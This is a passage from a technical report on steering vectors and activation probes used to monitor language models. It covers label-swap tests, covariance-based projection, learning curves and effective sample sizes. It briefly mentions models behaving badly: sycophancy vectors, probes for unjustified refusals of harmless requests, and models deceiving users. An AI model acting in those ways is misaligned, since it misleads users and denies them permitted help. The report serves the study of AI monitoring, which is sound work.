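| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
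| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Each number is the change in the log-likelihood gap between the target answer and the one it replaces, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length. A change of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about 100, so a developer who tested only the original labels would have thought the vectors were very effective.

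The vectors did carry some meaning. Suppose a vector raised its target letter, lowered the letter it steers away from by the same amount, and left the third unchanged. The average shift towards the intended meaning over the five new assignments would be minus one fifth of the shift towards the original letter, or about −0.7. The observed average was about 0.3.

Further tests varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the letter more than its position in the list. It was weaker with the new symbols, but a vector towards C still favoured Z and 3. Qwen was an exception because its vectors followed the meaning more than the letter in these tests.

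The effect also depended on the layer. Vectors from halfway through the models shifted answer probabilities by about 0.13 towards the intended meaning and 0.07 towards the original letter. At three quarters of the depth, the shift towards the letter was 0.22 and the shift towards the meaning was close to zero. For a different dataset, of social judgements labelled bad, ok or good, Gao and colleagues took the vectors from earlier layers in three of the four models. This may help explain why those vectors mostly shifted answers towards the intended meaning.

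To test projection, they found the directions that most affected the letters' logits. These directions contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing them eliminated nearly all of that effect, but the shift towards the intended meaning also fell, from 0.018 to 0.006. Building the vector from activations recorded before the model saw the options had much the same result, so neither repair left a useful vector.

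Label swapping worked better. Gao and colleagues built a vector under each of the six possible assignments, averaged the six and rescaled the result to the original length. They then measured how much more the vectors favoured the original letter than the intended meaning, with negative values favouring meaning:

| Model | Original vector | Vector averaged over assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
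| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |

The shift under the original labels fell from 4.62 to 1.26, so most of the apparent success had come from the letters. When the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the shift rose from 2.85 to 3.91. The test included the same six assignments used to build the averaged vector, which favours that vector, although it also included new symbols and orders.

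Neither kind of vector made the models better at judging which of two contexts deserved the higher label. A fixed vector pushes both contexts the same way, so it can make "expected" more likely in general without improving the judgement.

Multiple-choice results may not predict free text either. In a separate test on two Llama-2 models, a published refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice answers towards the refusing option but didn't increase refusals in written answers. A vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) made written answers more sycophantic but had no such effect on multiple-choice answers.

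### Contrastive covariance subspaces

Exchanging answer letters is easy, but rewriting every example on another topic is not. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, estimate which directions are irrelevant from the other concepts in a dataset, without matched copies. Their method, published in October 2026, works as follows:

1. Compute the average activation for each concept, and the average of those averages, called the grand mean.
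2. Measure how widely each concept's activations spread around the grand mean in every direction. For concept c this gives a matrix S_c, the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ, where μ is the grand mean.
3. For the target concept t, form A = S_t − r S̄, where S̄ is the average matrix for the other concepts and r sets how strongly to penalise their variation.
4. Keep the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. These are directions along which the target's activations spread widely and the others' don't.
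5. Project the difference between the target's average and the grand mean onto these directions. The result is the steering vector.

Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept and the second the topic, and the grand mean is (0, 0). The target's examples average 2 on the concept, with a variance of 1. Their topic value is 3 in 90% of cases and −3 in the rest, so it averages 2.4. The other concepts average 0 on both coordinates, with variances of 1 on the concept and 9 on the topic. Without projection, v = (2, 2.4), which puts 1.2 times as much weight on the topic as on the concept. Keeping one eigenvector reduces this ratio to 0.67 at r = 1 and 0.23 at r = 3.

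The penalty works because examples of the other concepts also vary by topic. If the cue varied only in the target's examples, the method would treat it as part of the concept and keep it. The method can therefore remove a topic or style that recurs across the dataset, but not a phrase that appears only in the target's examples.

Xenos and colleagues tested this on ten concepts by drawing about 90% of the examples from one of five topic groups. Without projection, the score of a vector from the grand mean fell 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. The projected vector scored 0.543, or 88% of its score on balanced data. Explicitly removing the topic direction using topic labels gave 0.583. The unprojected vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, compared with 0.071 for the projected one.

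The method therefore recovered most of the loss without topic labels, but it needs examples labelled by concept, for several concepts. The experiment was small, and topic is a broad feature that many concepts share. In the main comparison, the method beat six other steering methods on all three models and four benchmarks. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better on the benchmark used for the topic test (0.97 against 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B).

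### Swapping the order of two interventions

Developers sometimes add two steering vectors, for example one for honesty and one for politeness. If they add both at the same layer, the order doesn't matter because h + u + v = h + v + u. If they add one at an early layer and the other at a later layer, swapping the two vectors usually changes the result, even when the behaviours are unrelated.

Let F be the computation between the two layers. With u first, the later activation is F(h + u) + v. With v first, it is F(h + v) + u. If F acts approximately as a matrix J on small changes, the two results differ by

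(J − I)(u − v)

where I is the identity matrix. The difference is zero only if the layers in between leave u − v unchanged, so much of a measured asymmetry can come from where the vectors enter.

A developer can correct for this by first testing each vector alone at each layer. Suppose u changes the output by 3 at the early layer and 1 at the late one, while v changes it by 2 at both. If the vectors don't interact, putting u first changes the output by 3 + 2 = 5 and putting v first changes it by 2 + 1 = 3. Only a difference other than 2 between the two orders would be evidence that the vectors interact.

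### A symmetry test for steering vectors

The experiments above suggest a fuller test of a steering vector. This test is not an established method, although its central step, changing the labels while keeping the vector fixed, comes from Gao and colleagues.

1. Build the vector from both orders of every training question, then fix its layer and strength.
2. Write several versions of each test question by exchanging the options, replacing the letters with other symbols or words, and paraphrasing. Use at least one kind of change that played no part in building the vector or choosing its layer.
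3. For every version, measure the slope towards the intended answer, and subtract the average slope for random vectors of the same length.
4. Report the average slope, its spread across versions of the same question, and the share of questions with a negative slope in any version.
5. Repeat the test on questions that the model already answers correctly, and check the effect in free text.

The spread matters because a vector with a positive average slope can still push the model the wrong way in one order of a question. Slopes of 5 and −1 for the two orders average 2, the same as slopes of 3 and 1. The average matters too, because a vector that does nothing has a slope of 0 in both orders, and so no spread.

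A consistency check on a probe compares w·φ(x) with w·φ(gx), so it depends only on the layers up to the probe. The steering test also depends on the layers after the probe. In the two-coordinate example, the balanced direction (2, 0) passes the probe check because exchanging the options doesn't change its score for the wanted answer. As a steering vector, it can still have slopes of 3 and −1. A developer who uses one direction for both monitoring and steering therefore has to run both tests.

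Passing a symmetry test would not identify what a steering vector represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that many different vectors can produce indistinguishable behaviour. As with probes, a vector that follows popular belief instead of the truth could pass.

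## How many labelled examples a symmetry can save

A symmetry saves labels if a probe that uses it needs fewer labelled examples to reach the same accuracy as a probe that doesn't. The theorems on these savings assume idealised data, so the best evidence for real activations would be learning curves, which show how a probe's AUROC rises with the number of training examples.

### Learning curves for three concepts

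*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured such curves for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. The tests used 14 other collections of conversations, six for instruction following and four for each of the other concepts. The main probes read layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, and three smaller models served as a check.

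When the prompts to the four writing models described the kinds of conversation in the tests, the average AUROCs were:

| Training examples | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.804 | 0.639 | 0.587 |
| 30 | 0.884 | 0.838 | 0.636 |
| 80 | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.706 |
| 170 | 0.930 | 0.885 | 0.749 |
| 590 | 0.933 | 0.891 | 0.840 |

To compare curves that start and end at different heights, Checkervarty fitted each one with

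A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

where A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k is its steepness. At n = m the curve is halfway from L to U, so m is the half-gain size, the number of examples that brings half of the improvement. Its median was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

A developer needs many more examples than the half-gain size to train a good probe. If k is 1, for instance, 90% of the improvement takes nine times as many, or about 200 examples for the first two concepts and 1,500 for the third. The half-gain size also excludes the 290 to 1,908 real labelled conversations used to decide when to stop training each probe, so a developer with only 22 labels in total would probably do worse.

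The concept and the test collection together explained 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size, while the writing model, the probed model and the prompt explained less than 10%. Individual estimates are rough because the 95% interval spanned more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves.

### The coverage test

Instruction following might need more data simply because it is harder to read from activations. To test this, Checkervarty sorted the training conversations into kinds, one for each test collection. The kinds for instruction following include refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document that the user supplied, and answering an earlier question instead of the latest one. For each kind, Checkervarty trained probes on that kind alone, on all kinds, and on all kinds except that one, and then tested them on that kind. The medians for generated conversations were:

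| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain that remains without the own kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

(The test used newly fitted curves, so the medians for mixed data differ from the earlier ones.)

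Probes learned a single kind almost as quickly for instruction following as for the other two concepts. The main difference was how well training on one kind transferred to the other kinds. On a logarithmic scale, this difference in transfer accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other concepts, or 66% when the training conversations are real.

Transfer can also be one-way. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusal performed near chance on every other kind of instruction failure, but training on the other kinds gave 85% of the gain on refusals. The angle between probe directions is also a poor guide to how well kinds transfer. The directions for different kinds were about equally close to perpendicular for all three concepts, even though high-stakes examples transferred almost perfectly.

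Checkervarty suggests a rule for estimating how many mixed examples a probe needs to match one example of the right kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Here K is the number of kinds and T is the AUROC in the last row of the table. For instruction following, K = 6 and T = 0.80, so R = 3. The rule's estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value in 20 of 27 cases, which is accurate enough for a rough budget.

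### Copies that supply a missing kind

Checkervarty did not test symmetries, so we can only infer how they would affect these curves. Transformed copies should save labels if they supply a kind of input that the probe can't yet handle. For example, a developer could translate English requests that already have labels instead of labelling ten or so Swahili ones. The copies should add little if the probe already transfers to that kind of input, as English harmfulness probes do to French.

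By this reasoning, the concept that needs the most data may benefit least from symmetries. Paraphrasing or translating an unjustified refusal gives another unjustified refusal, and none of the common symmetries turns it into an answer to the wrong question, so the copies would not supply the missing kinds of failure. For high-stakes situations, examples of one kind already cover the other kinds so well that symmetries could save few labels. Symmetries look more promising when the missing kinds differ from the labelled ones in style or language.

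Before training on copies, a developer can check whether they are likely to save labels by running the original probe on verified copies of held-out conversations, which inherit their labels from the originals. If the probe's AUROC is as high on the copies as on the originals, training on copies is unlikely to save many labels. If it is much lower, the developer can refit a probe on the copies to find out whether the activations still contain the signal.

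### Forty conversations with three variants each

Suppose a developer has 40 labelled conversations and makes three verified variants of each, all with the same label as the original. The training set now has 160 examples, but they carry less information than 160 independent ones because each variant repeats much of its original.

The formula for effective sample size shows how much this matters. Take any number measured on each example, such as one coordinate of its activation, and let its variance be σ². Let ρ be the correlation between two versions of the same conversation. The sum over a group of m versions then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Adding up the groups and dividing by n², where n is the total number of examples, gives the variance of the overall average:

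(σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent examples it would be σ²/n. The n examples therefore estimate the average as precisely as

n_eff = n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the factor in brackets the design effect, traces it to work on surveys by Kish in 1965, and applies it to tests of classifiers. For the 160 examples, it gives:

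| Correlation between versions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 160 |
| 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 47 |
| 1 | 40 |

Each direction in the activations has its own correlation ρ. Paraphrases keep the topic and change the wording, so ρ might be 1 along a topic direction and 0.1 along a wording direction. For a difference-in-means probe, the 160 examples would then count as 40 independent examples when averaging out topic and 123 when averaging out wording.

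The effective size also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 rows of text from grouped documents were worth about 217 independent rows for estimating the median score and 621 for the 95th percentile. This matters when a developer uses copies to set an alarm threshold. If 200 harmless messages come in groups of four and their scores follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6 within groups, they are worth about 71 independent messages for estimating the average score and, by Noonan's calculation, 130 for setting a threshold with 1% false alarms.

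Negated copies can behave differently because their correlation can be negative. A cue that negation leaves unchanged, like the surface cue in the earlier example, enters the difference in means once with each sign and cancels out. Its correlation within the pair is therefore −1, and the factor in brackets is zero. With 80 independent statements and a cue that is randomly 3 or −3, the average would typically be off by 3/√80, or about 0.34. So 40 statements and their negations remove this cue better than 80 independent statements do.

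### Comparisons at equal label counts

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have directly tested whether symmetries make activation monitors more data-efficient. Such a test would compare the learning curves of augmented or tied probes with those of plain probes, using the same number of original labelled examples. The experiments with style-augmented probes and ten-language retraining measured how more varied data affects performance, not how many labels it replaces.

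In the closest experiment, Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write extra spam messages. Doubling the positive examples this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 on average, and the share of spam they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 10.4 percentage points. But the extra messages were new examples of spam, not transformed copies with a known label. Some were also very similar to one another, which lowers their effective number.

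Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that adding ordinary emails is a simpler way to make up for scarce positives. With one to ten spam messages, training on 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equally small number raised AUROC by 0.045 and the share of spam caught by 9.3 percentage points. A test of symmetries should therefore train the plain probe on all the ordinary traffic available, or it will exaggerate the value of copies made using the symmetry.

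David and colleagues compared augmented and plain probes on the same set of about 134,750 labelled messages. On messages with typing errors, the plain probe caught 85.4% of malicious ones at a 1% false-alarm rate. Training with random typing errors raised this to 93.8% and left performance on clean text almost unchanged. They caught more, 98.7%, by adding a short fixed text after each message and training the probe on the activation at the end of that text.

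This is good evidence that augmentation made the probe more robust, but a comparison at one training size cannot show how many labels it saved. Augmentation might raise the level U that the curve approaches without reducing the half-gain size. Checkervarty saw this pattern when a language model wrote several prompts for generating the same kind of conversation. The choice of prompt changed the final AUROC by up to 0.23, but among prompts that stayed close to the test conversations, the half-gain size changed by a factor of only about 1.2.

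Matched variants can also reveal information that a monitor can't use. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, made ten versions of arithmetic questions that differed in one digit, then tried to read the digit from the activation at the end of the prompt. A probe that first subtracted the average over all ten versions identified the digit on 79–96% of test questions. But a monitor receives only one version of each message, and probes that read one prompt at a time reached at most 52%, even after training on 45,249 questions. A single-prompt probe that Merin built from the differences between versions did no better than an ordinary probe.

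Older experiments on text classifiers compared edited examples with equal numbers of independent ones. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, asked people to make small edits to yes-no questions that would change the answer. With 3,700 questions in total, a classifier trained on groups of up to four related questions did about as well on two of three test sets as one trained on independent questions. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested a training set that Kaushik and colleagues had expanded from 1,700 examples to 8,300 with similar edits. The expanded set gave better results on new types of text than the 1,700 originals, but no better than 8,300 independent examples. On a test involving negation, it did worse than either.

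In these experiments, edited copies were sometimes worth nearly as much as independent examples, probably partly because many edits changed the label, which can make the correlation low or negative. Paraphrases lack this advantage because they keep the label. Both experiments also involved training whole language models. In Khashabi and colleagues' experiment, people had to answer every edited question, so the edits did not save labels as a known symmetry would.

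### A direct test of label savings

A direct test would fix the number of labelled originals, N, at several values between 10 and 320 and train five probes at each:

- **Plain:** the N originals.
- **Augmented:** the originals and three verified variants of each.
- **Repeated:** four identical copies of each original, to check whether the larger training set matters by itself.
- **Consistent:** the originals, with a penalty when variants get different scores, or with tied weights if the developer knows the transformation.
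- **Independent:** 4N labelled originals, to show what the variants would be worth if they were independent.

All versions of a conversation would have to be in either the training data or the test data, not split between them. Any labels used to choose the layer or the strength of the penalty would count towards N. The test data should include originals, variants and natural text of the kind the variants imitate, such as requests that Spanish speakers wrote themselves.

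In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) train one probe on 400 medical facts in textbook prose and another on 400 facts divided equally among four styles, then test both on the same held-out facts. Because both training sets are the same size, this design would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

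The result could be an exchange rate like the one that Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, used for images:

extra labels = f_plain⁻¹(f_aug(N)) − N

where each f gives the AUROC at a given number of originals. On the instruction-following curve above, 80 examples give 0.706 and 170 give 0.749. If variants of the 80 examples also raised AUROC to 0.749, they would be worth 90 extra labels. The rate can change with N. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments, a mixture of strong distortions was worth about 100,000 extra images at a training size of 50,000, but its value then fell faster than that of simple mirroring.

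The comparison should also include the cost of the variants. Let r be the cost of a usable variant divided by the cost of a labelled original, including the time spent on checking and on variants that fail the check. A group of m versions costs as much as 1 + (m − 1)r originals, so by the effective-sample-size formula variants are worth their cost if

[1 + (m − 1)ρ][1 + (m − 1)r] < m

Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 for an edited question and estimated $0.60 for a new one, so r is one third. At that ratio, groups of four are worth making only if ρ is below one third. Huang and colleagues cite one to three minutes to write a variant by hand, so the 120 variants in the example would take two to six hours. But if a developer can't get more originals at any reasonable price, as with confirmed cases of a model deceiving its users, r is close to zero and variants are worth making for almost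 any ρ below 1.
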